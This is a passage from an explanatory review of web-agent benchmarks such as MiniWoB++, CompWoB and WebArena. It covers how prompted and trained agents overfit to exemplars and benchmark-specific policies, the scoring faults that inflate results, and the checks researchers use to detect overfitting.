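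The trained agents were WebGUM, HTML-T5 and HTML-T5++, all language models with at most three billion parameters. Furuta and colleagues built HTML-T5++ by rebalancing the data used to train HTML-T5. They added 77,000 demonstrations of 16 tasks that had too few, then halved the number of episodes for the easy tasks. This raised the average score on 56 MiniWoB++ tasks from 85.6% to 95.2%, though they chose the best of five data mixtures by that same average, so a little of the gain may be due to chance. They generated the extra demonstrations by running Synapse, so some of HTML-T5++'s skill came from hand-written exemplars.

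### How far the scores fell

The last column of the table covers a second version of the tasks, described below, in which the instruction lists the steps in a different order.

| Agent | MiniWoB++ | CompWoB | CompWoB, reordered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| AdaPlanner (GPT-3.5) | 92.9% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Synapse (GPT-3.5) | 98.5% | 25.4% | 16.0% |
| Average of the three prompted agents | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
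| HTML-T5++ | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |
| Average of the three trained agents | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

The prompted agents' success rate fell from well above that of the trained agents to less than half of it. They often skipped a step or chose the wrong kind of action. For example, when told to select "yE" and then enter "Juan" into a text field, Synapse typed both into the text field and never ticked the "yE" checkbox.

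The tasks' extra length explains only a small part of the drop. If an agent completed each part 94% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 88% of two-part tasks and 61% of eight-part tasks. Its average over CompWoB's mix of task lengths would be about 85%.

The 94.0% starting point is probably too high, however, because it averages the scores each agent's developers published. When Furuta and colleagues ran RCI on six of the original tasks with its recommended settings, it averaged 84.5%. On click-option it scored 56%, compared with the published 100%. An agent that completed each part 84.5% of the time would still average about 65% on CompWoB, more than twice what RCI achieved.

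The trained agents also had trouble with combinations of tasks. HTML-T5++ fell to 61.5% on these, though it scored 100% on each of the 25 easy MiniWoB++ tasks for which it has a result, so errors on the individual tasks can't explain the drop.

The comparison between trained and prompted agents somewhat favours the trained ones, because their training included many demonstrations of every part, while a prompted agent had exemplars for two parts at most. The comparison is fairest on the 20 tasks made from two easy parts, where RCI had exemplars for both. HTML-T5++ still scored much higher on these tasks, at 73.9% against 46.9% for RCI.

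Prompted agents had particular difficulty with tasks that include a change of page. On the five such tasks, HTML-T5++ succeeded in 69.8% of episodes, AdaPlanner in 18.4% and Synapse in none. RCI succeeded in only 11.6%, even with GPT-4. This fits the criticism by Li and colleagues that RCI has to plan for pages it hasn't seen.

### Does a matching exemplar solve the problem?

Furuta and colleagues then gave RCI two exemplars of each of the 20 tasks that joined two easy parts, mainly to check that the tasks were feasible. The results also help explain why prompted agents failed.

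| Exemplars in RCI's prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | – |
| The two parts, separately | 46.9% | 71.5% |
| The joined task | 56.8% | 82.9% |

With GPT-4, exemplars that matched the joined task eliminated 40% of the remaining failures and brought the success rate close to the 88% expected when each of the two parts succeeds 94% of the time. So the model could usually do the joined task, but did it less reliably when the prompt showed only the parts. This is direct evidence that the original exemplars were partly tied to the original tasks.

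The mismatch can be only part of the explanation. Matching exemplars added 10 to 11 points with either model, while replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added about 25 points with either set of exemplars. GPT-3.5 still failed 43% of the time when its exemplars matched the task exactly. It was weak at following longer instructions, which wasn't visible in its near-perfect scores on short tasks.

The exemplars of the parts also helped, raising GPT-3.5's success rate from 32.0% to 46.9%. Some of the knowledge in them carried over, but less than expected from the MiniWoB++ scores.

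The stronger model, GPT-4, also removed most of the trained agents' advantage on two-part tasks, where RCI with the original exemplars came within 2.4 points of HTML-T5++. Over all 50 tasks, RCI with GPT-4 scored 56.0%, behind HTML-T5++ but slightly ahead of the average for the three trained agents. Synapse rose to 41.4% with GPT-4, and AdaPlanner to 29.5% with text-davinci-003, an older model that was better at writing code. The remaining failures were often small slips, such as looking for a link called "augue" when the page spelled it "Augue".

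Writing a matching prompt example for every combination of tasks isn't practical. The 104 tasks in MiniWoB++ can be combined in twos and threes in more than 180,000 ways, and real users can ask for things that no designer has listed.

### Reordered instructions

The same study also reports a contrary result. Furuta and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that they no longer listed the actions in the order the agent must perform them. One rewritten instruction was "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The page and the required actions stayed the same.

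This change lowered the prompted agents' average success rate by 6.9 points and the trained agents' by 23.8. The prompted agents had less room to fall because they started at 24.9%, but their relative drop was also smaller, at 28% compared with 43% for the trained agents. RCI with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 43.5%, which put it ahead of HTML-T5++ at 34.3%.

Training had evidently fitted the trained agents to the wording of MiniWoB++ instructions. They were better than prompted agents at combining familiar pages but worse at understanding unfamiliar sentences. GPT-4 had learned from a much wider range of text, which probably helped it interpret the word "after".

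Exemplars can cause a similar problem. Furuta and colleagues suggest that RCI's exemplars encouraged the model to carry out each clause as it came, because their instructions all list the steps in order. Even with exemplars of the two-part tasks, RCI's success rate with GPT-4 on the 20 tasks fell from 82.9% to 71.8% when the instructions listed the steps out of order.

### Synapse on real websites

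CompWoB changes how tasks are combined, but its pages still consist of MiniWoB++ parts. Mind2Web can be used to test agents on unfamiliar websites. It contains recorded human demonstrations on real sites, split into a training set and three test sets: new tasks on familiar sites, tasks on new sites of a familiar kind, and tasks on new kinds of site.

Zheng and colleagues filled Synapse's exemplar library from the training set only. They tested the agent with GPT-3.5, adding its components one at a time. All rows except the last give step success, the share of steps on which the agent chose both the right element and the right action.

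| Version of the agent | Familiar sites | New sites | New kinds of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, the earlier agent | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Synapse with shortened pages only | 25.2% | 19.6% | 24.3% |
| With the same exemplars for every task | 29.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| With exemplars chosen from the library | 30.6% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Whole tasks completed by the last version | 2.4% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

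The library added 1.4 points on familiar sites, 1.5 on new sites and 0.2 on new kinds of site. With another model, CodeLlama-7B, it added 1.9 points on familiar sites and 1.0 on new sites, but lowered the score by 0.2 on new kinds of site. Zheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to how closely the library's exemplars resembled the task. The average distance between the exemplars and the task, measured as in the MiniWoB++ search, almost doubled from familiar sites to new kinds of site. They suggest that unrelated exemplars may even have made the model perform worse.

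This is some evidence that the library helps mainly when it already contains something similar. But the gain was small even on familiar sites, so it could not shrink much elsewhere. Most of Synapse's lead over MindAct came from shorter pages and the trajectory format, and much of that lead remained on new kinds of site.

Mind2Web has much more complex pages than MiniWoB++ and stricter scoring, and its tasks take 7.7 steps on average, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference between 2.4% on Mind2Web and 99.2% on MiniWoB++ to overfitting. The scoring is stricter because Mind2Web is a fixed set of recordings. At each step, the agent sees the page as the human demonstrator reached it and must choose the same action. If the demonstrator used a menu and the agent would have used the search box, the agent fails that step even if its own route would have worked. The agent completes the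 task only if it matches every step.

More recent work often lets the agent use the site and judges the outcome. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 47.3% on Mind2Web with Qwen3.5-9B and 52.3% with Qwen3.5-27B, using a language model to judge success from screenshots and the agent's actions. These figures reflect both new models and new scoring, so they don't show how much agents have improved on unfamiliar sites. The paper also found that shopping, travel and entertainment tasks remained difficult, because they depend on pop-ups and procedures particular to each site.

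### One demonstration from a new site

Synapse's library could not help with new kinds of site because nobody had added exemplars from them. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single human demonstration can help. They put one demonstration in the prompt of SeeAct, a web agent that runs on GPT-4o and reads both screenshots and HTML, and tested it on the remaining tasks in Mind2Web and VisualWebArena. VisualWebArena simulates a forum, a shop and a classified-ads site and scores the outcome.

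| Test | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new sites | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Mind2Web, new kinds of site | 19.9% | 24.1% |
| VisualWebArena | 18.0% | 23.2% |

These figures are success rates for whole tasks. Verma and colleagues also trained CogAgent, an open 18-billion-parameter model, to adapt quickly, then adjusted its weights on two demonstrations from each new site or kind of site. Across both methods, the gains ranged from 3.4 to 7.2 points.

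In a smaller test on familiar sites, SeeAct's success rate was 15.4% with no demonstration, 22.5% with one, and only 24.8% with ten. Demonstrations that included screenshots worked better than those in text alone.

A single demonstration can be an easy way to prepare an agent for a particular website, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the site. For new kinds of site, Verma and colleagues used one demonstration for each broad category, so the demonstration usually came from a different website than the test. The agent may have learned mainly what a good sequence of actions looks like. The study compared it with an agent given no demonstration, so testing this explanation would require a further comparison with an agent given a demonstration from an unrelated site.

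### Transfer tests with newer models

Agents can also fail when a page changes even if their prompts were not written for that page. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents the same 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in eight versions of the same apps. The versions differed in colours, fonts, language and content. They used the agents' standard prompts and settings where these existed. Over more than 10,000 runs, the success rates of many agents varied by more than 50% between versions. The average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4%.

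Some of the versions contained misleading descriptions or adversarial text, so harmless changes in appearance may not explain the widest swings. Still, the results suggest caution in interpreting tests like CompWoB, because a drop in success when a page changes could mean either that the prompt overfitted or that the model is unreliable. The experiment with matching exemplars is valuable because it changes only the exemplars, not the task or the model.

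Recent studies of trained agents are often stricter about testing them on unfamiliar websites or tasks. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) trains agents on copies of real websites, excluding any site that overlaps with the test. It also reports that ADP, an existing set of agent training data, doesn't consistently help agents based on Qwen models and can make them worse. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains an agent on WebArena's sites and tests it on unfamiliar tasks, including 125 from MiniWoB++. In 2023, by contrast, developers prepared their agents on MiniWoB++ itself.

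Pham-Dinh and colleagues found a gap between performance on parts of tasks and on whole tasks, similar to the one in CompWoB. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on about 3,100 short trajectories, most of which practised a single skill such as filtering a list with a slider. On 13 websites not used in training, the model's success rate on single skills rose by 24.9 points, but this practice didn't translate directly into success on full tasks.

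They then added a planner, an untrained copy of the same model that breaks a task into steps and passes them to the trained copy one at a time. With both changes, success on full tasks at the unseen sites rose by 19.4 points. It also rose by 9.3 points on WebArena-Lite, 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager, three outside benchmarks whose trajectories they hadn't used for training.

The planner works because each instruction it passes on resembles one that the trained model has practised. A planner might also have helped the prompted agents on CompWoB by splitting each joined instruction at "and then" and giving them one part at a time, with the exemplars for that part. If success had then returned to about 85%, the original exemplars would have been adequate for each part, and the agents' main weakness would have been dividing up the task.

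## Does the same problem appear on newer web benchmarks?

The problem has appeared on at least one newer benchmark, WebArena, which was released in July 2023. SteP, the agent at the top of WebArena's public ranking in mid-2024, used instructions that its developers had written for the benchmark's own tasks. This happened even though WebArena has realistic websites, which should give an agent fewer quirks to exploit than MiniWoB++'s miniature pages.

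### Realistic sites with a fixed set of tasks

WebArena consists of working copies of six websites, which researchers run on their own machines. The sites are an online shop, a content management system for running a shop, a forum modelled on Reddit, GitLab, a map and Wikipedia. The agent can also use a calculator and a scratchpad. Kapoor and colleagues give two examples of the benchmark's 812 tasks: posting a question on a forum related to New York City, and finding the addresses of all US international airports within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls.

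WebArena's tasks come from templates, as they do in MiniWoB++. *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) lists templates such as "Show {product} listings by {order}", where each task supplies a different product and sorting order. But WebArena doesn't generate new episodes from random seeds. Each template has a few fixed versions, usually three to five, so a developer can study every task in the test.

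### How SteP works

Sodhi and colleagues wanted to avoid putting instructions for every kind of task into one long prompt. SteP instead has a library of shorter prompts, called policies, each with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask. The agent keeps its active policies in a stack, a list in which only the top item is in control:

1. A base policy starts at the top of the stack and receives the instruction and the text of the current page.
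2. The policy in control can act on the page, for example by clicking a link.
3. It can also call another policy, which goes on top of the stack and takes control.
4. When a policy finishes, the program removes it from the stack and passes its result to the policy below.

If the task is to find every commit (saved code change) that a user has made in any project, one search policy goes through the list of projects and calls a second search policy to go through each project's commits. The model sees only the instructions for its current subtask. SteP used less than half as much input text per successful task as an agent with one long prompt.

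The agent's policies were originally more general. *HeaP* (Sodhi, Branavan and McDonald, 2023) describes the first version, in which the policies handled parts of a page, such as filling in a text box or choosing a date. A language model helped to produce the prompts from recorded human demonstrations. The WebArena test covered only 125 tasks from 12 templates, on GitLab and the map. For the full benchmark, Sodhi and colleagues wrote 14 main policies by hand, each for a kind of task on a particular site. A policy for finding orders in WebArena's shop is much less likely to work on many websites than one for choosing dates.

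### What the policies contain

The find_user policy handles forum tasks that need a particular person's page. Its instruction is to add "/user/" and the person's name to the end of the forum's web address. For a user called AdamCannon, the agent goes straight to the address ending in /user/AdamCannon without having to look for a link.

The search_order policy, for questions about past purchases in the shop, is more detailed. It includes where to find the orders, that the newest come first, and that a cancelled order doesn't count as money spent. For requests to change the delivery address on an order, the instruction is "you can't. Reply stop [N/A]". WebArena includes some impossible tasks, whose expected answer is "N/A". The prompt already contains the answer to any task with this request, so the agent doesn't have to find out whether the shop allows the change.

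With these policies and GPT-4 Turbo, SteP completed 33.5% of 804 tasks, compared with 14.9% for an earlier GPT-4 agent. The gain was 48 percentage points on the forum and 14 to 18 points on each of the other sites. Sodhi and colleagues note that the policies cover a larger share of the templates on the forum and in the shop. The forum result fits the idea that the gain came from task-specific knowledge, but the shop's gain was no larger than GitLab's.

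The results for individual templates are more mixed. The table pairs six templates with the policy that most resembles each, judging by the policy's description and example. The "one long prompt" agent had instructions and examples from the same library in a single prompt of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Task template | Similar policy | Earlier agent | One long prompt | SteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List customers who complained about an item | search_reviews | 0% | 0% | 100% |
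| Create a GitLab group with given members | create_group | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Find a user's commits to a project | find_commits | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Find a customer by phone number | search_customer | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Check whether the latest issue on a topic is closed | search_issues | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Show product listings in a given order | list_products | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each percentage is based on only about five tasks, so a single row is weak evidence. But a matching policy didn't guarantee success. The list_products policy even includes the URL suffix that sorts products by price, and SteP still did no better on that template than the earlier agent.

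The stack itself probably helped too. Across all tasks, the agent with one long prompt scored 23%, ten points below SteP, although both drew on the same library. Part of that gap may be because not all of the library fit into 8,000 tokens. Sodhi and colleagues didn't test the stack on WebArena without site-specific policies, so we can't tell how much it would add on an unfamiliar site.

### The case against the leaderboard score

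By July 2024, SteP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues used SteP as a case study of how developers can overfit an agent to a benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise the find_user policy as brittle because it would stop working if the forum changed its URL structure. Real websites often change in this way, but WebArena's copies stay the same. They add that an agent might call policies dozens of times in one task, so even small risks of failure would add up. Dozens of calls seems too high for SteP, which took about ten actions per task on average, but one broken policy could still make every task that depends on it fail.

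Their more serious objection is that WebArena holds out no tasks or sites to test general ability on the web, which its developers seem to have wanted to measure. Kapoor and colleagues expect SteP to be drastically less accurate on unseen sites, because none of its hand-written policies would work there, but they didn't run the experiment. SteP could still click and type without a matching policy, so its success rate might fall towards that of the earlier agent rather than to zero.

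Kapoor and colleagues also defend SteP's developers. They write that the design choices make sense because the aim was to build policies that can be combined to complete fixed tasks known in advance. They blame the benchmark for lacking a held-out set that would have exposed the difference between preparation and general ability. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that, for any new type of site, someone who knows it has to identify the common subtasks and write a policy for each.

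Some evidence suggests that smaller policies can be reused. SteP averaged 96% on 45 MiniWoB++ tasks with examples from only six of them. To book a flight, for instance, it combined policies for filling in text and choosing a date. This supports combining policies, but it doesn't show that the WebArena policies would work elsewhere.

### Fewer human examples, but not necessarily less tuning

The agent in *AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes its own instructions instead of using policies written by people, but it still prepares on practice tasks. A planner attempts these tasks by writing code, and a second model reads each attempt and adds or corrects rules. A third model then organises the rules into a manual for the planner to use in the test.

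The agents compared on WebArena's forum tasks included ReAct, which has the model write down its reasoning before each action, and AutoGuide, which derives guidelines from recorded attempts.

| Agent | Examples listed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2 | 6.0% |
| AutoGuide | 19 | 43.7% |
| AutoManual's planner, without the manual | 1 | 51.1% |
| SteP | 14 | 55.0% |
| AutoManual | 1 | 65.1% |

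AutoManual appears to do best with the least help, but differences between models could explain part of the ranking. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the manual, but they do not say which model they tested for these results. Their list of the models used with each method leaves out SteP and AutoGuide. ReAct's 6.0% also matches the score that Sodhi and colleagues give for the original WebArena agent, so it may come from an older run.

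The example counts aren't comparable either. SteP's 14 is probably the number of policies in its main library, only two of which are for the forum. The planner scored 51.1% without the manual and 14 points more with it, so most of its lead over ReAct didn't come from learned rules. The forum has only about 100 tasks, which gives a single run a standard error of about five points, so even the order of the top three agents is uncertain.

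AutoManual also needed practice on the benchmark. On MiniWoB++, Chen and colleagues usually gave the agent a human example of the search-engine task, which showed how to turn to the next page of results. When they replaced it with an example of entering text, the average on nine templates with GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 94.5% to 92.8%. Through practice, the agent had worked out for itself that any result after the third is on a later page. Sun and colleagues had written much the same knowledge into AdaPlanner's prompt by hand, so both prompts contained facts about the same simulated page.

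### Other ways to tune an agent

Agents can also store their own successful solutions and reuse them. Chen and colleagues describe a weakness of this method called path dependence, in which the agent copies an old solution even when the new task needs a different one. In a text-based household simulation, an agent stored a solution that worked when two objects were in the same place, then failed when it repeated that solution with the objects in different places. On tasks with two objects, the agent succeeded 39.2% of the time with stored solutions and notes on past failures, and 90.2% of the time when it also had a manual of general rules. The rules carried over to new situations better than copied solutions did, though they came from practice in the same simulation.

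A prompt can also suit one version of a model better than another. Chen and colleagues reran AdaPlanner's published code with a later version of GPT-3.5. AdaPlanner's success rate fell from the published 88% to 22.2% on guess-number, and from 98% to 33.3% on login-user-popup. Both are among the templates for which Sun and colleagues had written especially helpful exemplars. AdaPlanner still scored 100% on the search-engine and terminal tasks, so the exemplars still worked on some tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the released code may differ from the code behind the original results, or that the method is very sensitive to the model version.

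Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark by using the automatic optimisers described earlier or by training a model on the benchmark's own sites. The studies of these methods don't show how many leading agents depend on them.

Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting a much more serious problem for agents than contamination (test items appearing in a model's training data), because developers can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent. Training on a benchmark's own sites makes the distinction less clear, because that knowledge then ends up in the model's weights.

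### Scoring faults are a separate problem

A benchmark can also misjudge an agent's answers, even if nobody has tuned the agent. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that WebArena's text matching accepts an answer that contains the right phrase among irrelevant material. For impossible tasks, the language model that judges the answer accepts an empty reply. They estimate that such faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. *WebArena Verified* (2025) describes a corrected version, whose developers checked all 812 tasks and replaced the loose text matching. The original benchmark had also marked some correct attempts as failures, and the corrections reduced the number of these by about 11% for one baseline agent. These repairs make scores more accurate but don't change the sites, so an agent with instructions for those sites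 would keep most of its advantage.

Kapoor and colleagues also found faults of this kind in SteP's evaluation, which counted some failed tasks as successes and left out eight tasks. Counting those eight as failures would lower SteP's reported score only from 33.5% to 33.2%. The forum also limits how often a user can post, so tasks that involve posting are more likely to fail when researchers run them one after another.

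The corrected benchmark also changes how agents report impossible tasks. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation, an agent must now give a specific reason, such as a lack of permission, instead of a general "N/A". This makes it harder to score by guessing, but a developer could still write the correct reason into the prompt.

### Scores in 2026

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested several models separately on the corrected WebArena. GPT-5.2 scored 60.1%, GPT-5 mini 55.0% and the small open model gpt-oss-20b 37.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with SteP's because the scoring differs. Still, a small open model now does about as well as SteP, which led the ranking in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo and hand-written policies. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

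OpAgent, from CodeFuse AI, leads Steel.dev's *WebArena* ranking with 71.6%, compared with about 78% for people. Steel.dev last updated the ranking in May 2026. Such a ranking can't show how much of an agent's success comes from preparation for WebArena's sites.

*WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 applications, and the best agent in its evaluation, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of them. The tasks also require audio and video, so the lower score isn't evidence that agents had overfitted to the original WebArena. Having more applications does make hand-tuning more work, since 20 would need nearly 60 policies at SteP's rate of about three per site. But a language model could write many of them, as AutoManual's model did for the forum.

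WebArena's copies of websites never change. Benchmarks such as Online-Mind2Web use live websites instead, but changes to a site can break the scoring. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, which made one leading agent's success rate 28 percentage points too low. An agent with outdated instructions would also do badly on changed sites, so researchers have to check whether the agent or the benchmark failed.

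### Can agents cope when a site fails?

Websites also fail temporarily at times, but WebArena's copies normally don't. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested how agents cope with such failures by placing a program between the agent and the website that can delay a page or replace it with an error message. They used three benchmarks, each with a different agent running on GPT-4o. SteP attempted 660 WebArena tasks, a second agent worked on REAL, which copies popular sites such as Amazon and LinkedIn, and a third worked on WebVoyager, which uses live sites.

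| Condition | SteP on WebArena | REAL's agent | WebVoyager's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with advice to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with advice to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

All three agents did much worse with network errors. SteP lost about 70% of its successes, no more than the others, so this isn't evidence that its hand-written policies made it unusually fragile. A person would reload the page, but SteP often gave up, and its average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2.

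Without faults, SteP scored 12.4%, far below the 33.5% that Sodhi and colleagues reported, and this gap is harder to explain. Kara and colleagues found that their program didn't reduce accuracy when it introduced no faults. They left out the map tasks, but SteP had done slightly worse than average on those, so leaving them out should have raised its score. They don't investigate the gap, but the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o may have contributed. Some instructions may also not have suited the new installation, since the published find_user policy includes the address of the developers' own test server as an example.

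They also tried adding a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error "rather than using Google". WebVoyager's agent recovered almost completely, while SteP made up only part of its loss and REAL's agent gained little or nothing. The instruction was good general advice for all three agents, but it also corrected a specific habit of WebVoyager's agent, which was designed to go to Google when it met an error.

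## How can overfitting to exemplars be detected?

No single test proves that an agent has overfitted to its exemplars, but several checks can rule out other explanations for a high score. The checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. Researchers should first check the scoring by running an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the scoring counted empty replies to impossible requests as successes.

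### Read the prompts and code

Researchers can search a scaffold for task names, page element identifiers, fixed dates and code that runs for only one task. The 2023 agents contain all of these. For example, RCI has a fixed list of exemplars for each task, and Synapse's book-flight material includes the date 12/31/2016 and the element class "flight".

Sometimes the code contains the whole solution. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) prints part of a scaffold that an automated optimiser, Meta-Harness, produced for ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The code lists likely locations for 47 objects, recognises tasks by fixed sentence patterns, and links "cool" to the fridge, "heat" to the microwave and "clean" to the sink. It never calls Qwen3.5-0.8B, the language model it was meant to support, so the agent's score doesn't measure that model's ability.

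You usually can't tell from reading a prompt how much benchmark-specific material raised the score. In the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, copied answers filled nearly half of the prompts but explained little of the gain. A prompt can also be overfitted without containing obvious task details, because a general-sounding rule may have come from failures on one template.

### Rerun the agent on fresh seeds

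The next check is to freeze the prompt and run it on new episodes of the same templates. A large drop in score suggests selection luck. Fifty new episodes of one template may be too few to detect the drop of almost nine points in the earlier best-of-ten example. With 50 episodes for each of 54 templates, the standard error of the average would be about 0.8 points, so a drop of that size would be obvious. A stable score doesn't rule out overfitting, because knowledge of a template helps on every episode generated from it.

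WebArena has no fresh seeds, so researchers can only repeat the same tasks. Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times and found that many of the reported scores were higher than the scores from all five reruns. An ordinary run has a one-in-six chance of beating five others, so a single case is weak evidence of a problem, but many cases suggest a systematic one. Possible causes include lucky runs and differences in evaluation code.

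### Remove the exemplars or swap them

If an agent depends on exemplars that match its task, its score should fall when they come from a different one. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this with ReAct, the reason-then-act method described earlier. The figures below come from the expanded version by Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

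For each ALFWorld task, ReAct's prompt contains two exemplars of the same type of task. The six types are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, cleaning an object, heating one, cooling one and examining one. All six take place in the same simulated home and share up to 80% of their actions. Bhambri and colleagues kept the tasks unchanged and replaced one or both exemplars with exemplars of another type, such as cooling exemplars for a cleaning task. Another version of the prompt contained six exemplars, one of each type.

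They ran the GPT-3.5 models on 134 tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60. The success rates were:

| Model | Two matching exemplars | One matching, one other | Two of another type | One of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | too long for the model |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7% | 20% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% | 50% |

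Every model almost always failed when it had no matching exemplar. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly imitating their exemplars rather than reasoning about the task. They also write that a single mismatched exemplar significantly reduces performance, but the table shows a clear drop only for GPT-3.5-Instruct. The other models did about as well with one matching exemplar as with two.

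The collapse might also have occurred because the replacement exemplars didn't show a command the model needed. The rest of ReAct's prompt only tells the model to interact with a household and doesn't list the available commands, so the model also has to learn them from the exemplars. For a task that required putting an object somewhere, the replacements showed how to examine an object, which an agent could do without putting anything down. A model that had never seen the command for putting an object down might fail even if it knew what to do.

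One result is harder to explain this way. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects somewhere but its exemplars showed how to put only one. The agent needed no new commands and only had to repeat the procedure. The result comes from a single task type, with about 22 instances if the 134 were spread evenly across types, but the drop is too large to be chance.

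The study didn't include a run without exemplars, so it can't separate the benefit of a matching exemplar from the harm of a misleading one. A better design has four versions of the prompt: no exemplars, exemplars from another task, matching exemplars, and a full list of commands without exemplars. If the last version works as well as matching exemplars, the agent mainly needed to know the commands.

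Small changes to a prompt can also make an agent fail for trivial reasons, such as formatting. The Claude models scored 0% until Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to reply with only an action, but the same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o scored 0% with every ALFWorld prompt because it put explanations before its actions. Researchers should therefore count invalid actions separately from other failures. These models are now old, and newer ones may depend much less on exemplars.

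A small change in the average can also hide large changes on individual tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compares an agent's results on 165 web tasks with and without written guidance. With the guidance, the agent had 20 new successes and 14 new failures, a net gain of six tasks. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time. The individual changes are still useful because they identify which tasks to examine. In one failure, for example, the agent followed an incomplete hint about finding nearby places.

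### Remove a whole family of similar tasks

Removing the exemplars for one task may not be enough to detect overfitting if the library still has exemplars for a very similar task, as it did for most of Synapse's 16 "unseen" tasks. A stricter test removes the exemplars for the whole group of similar tasks, along with any hints and page filters written for them.

Evaluators can detect overfitting by grouping the tasks into families before looking at any scores, then testing each family with its own material removed from the prompt. This takes little more computation than an ordinary evaluation, because each task still runs only once per seed. Most of the work is deciding which tasks belong together. Login-user and login-user-popup are clearly one family, but a login form and a flight form also share skills such as typing into a text box.

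If an agent's score stays high without exemplars of closely related tasks, the agent doesn't need them. But removing the exemplars doesn't remove what the designers learned from those tasks and put into the general instructions, so this test may underestimate overfitting.

Developers can run a similar check while building an agent. *TransHarness* describes an optimiser for coding agents that learns rules by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. It then replays the rules on other tasks and discards those that depend on details of the original task. Using 300 attempts from outside the test benchmarks, the optimiser improved strong agents on several of those benchmarks.

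### Change the page or the wording

Researchers can also keep the task and change the labels, layout or instruction. The best changes target something that the prompt relies on. For Synapse's book-flight task, they could open the calendar in a different month or rename the "flight" class. For AdaPlanner's search-engine task, they could rearrange the navigation bar. If the agent fails only after such a change, that is strong evidence that it relied on the changed detail.

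*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) introduces a tool for such tests. It changes how one part of a page works while keeping the instruction and success conditions the same. In two versions of a train-booking task, for example, the agent either picks the date from a pop-up calendar or types it. The page records each selection as it happens, so the scoring works for both versions. Of the benchmark's 152 tasks, 87 are variants made from 25 originals, and 82 of the variants change exactly one control.

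Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. They warn that a gap doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the task or couldn't operate the new control, so researchers still have to read the trajectories. They haven't published separate results for the variants.

Changing only a page's appearance may not test an agent at all. *Affora* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in every attempt across extreme combinations of themes and layouts, as long as the page's underlying structure stayed intact. Success varied when the same tasks used different libraries of buttons, menus and other components. For an agent that reads HTML, a new colour scheme is therefore a much weaker test than new element names.

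A changed page can also be easier for an agent to use. *TimeWarp* (2026) describes six versions of each of its websites, with the same tasks and data but designs modelled on different eras of the web. The older designs tend to have simpler HTML, which can help agents that read text.

General-purpose agents also lose some performance on changed pages. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with the same controller on 149 tasks across ten simulated websites, running each task on the normal site and under six kinds of disruption. The table shows the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page, not the share of whole tasks completed.

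| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal page | 55.5% | 55.0% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Shifted and rotated elements | 49.1% | 41.6% | 54.8% | 100% |
| Cluttered HTML | 49.6% | 51.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 29.0% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 100% |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 23.4% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 100% |

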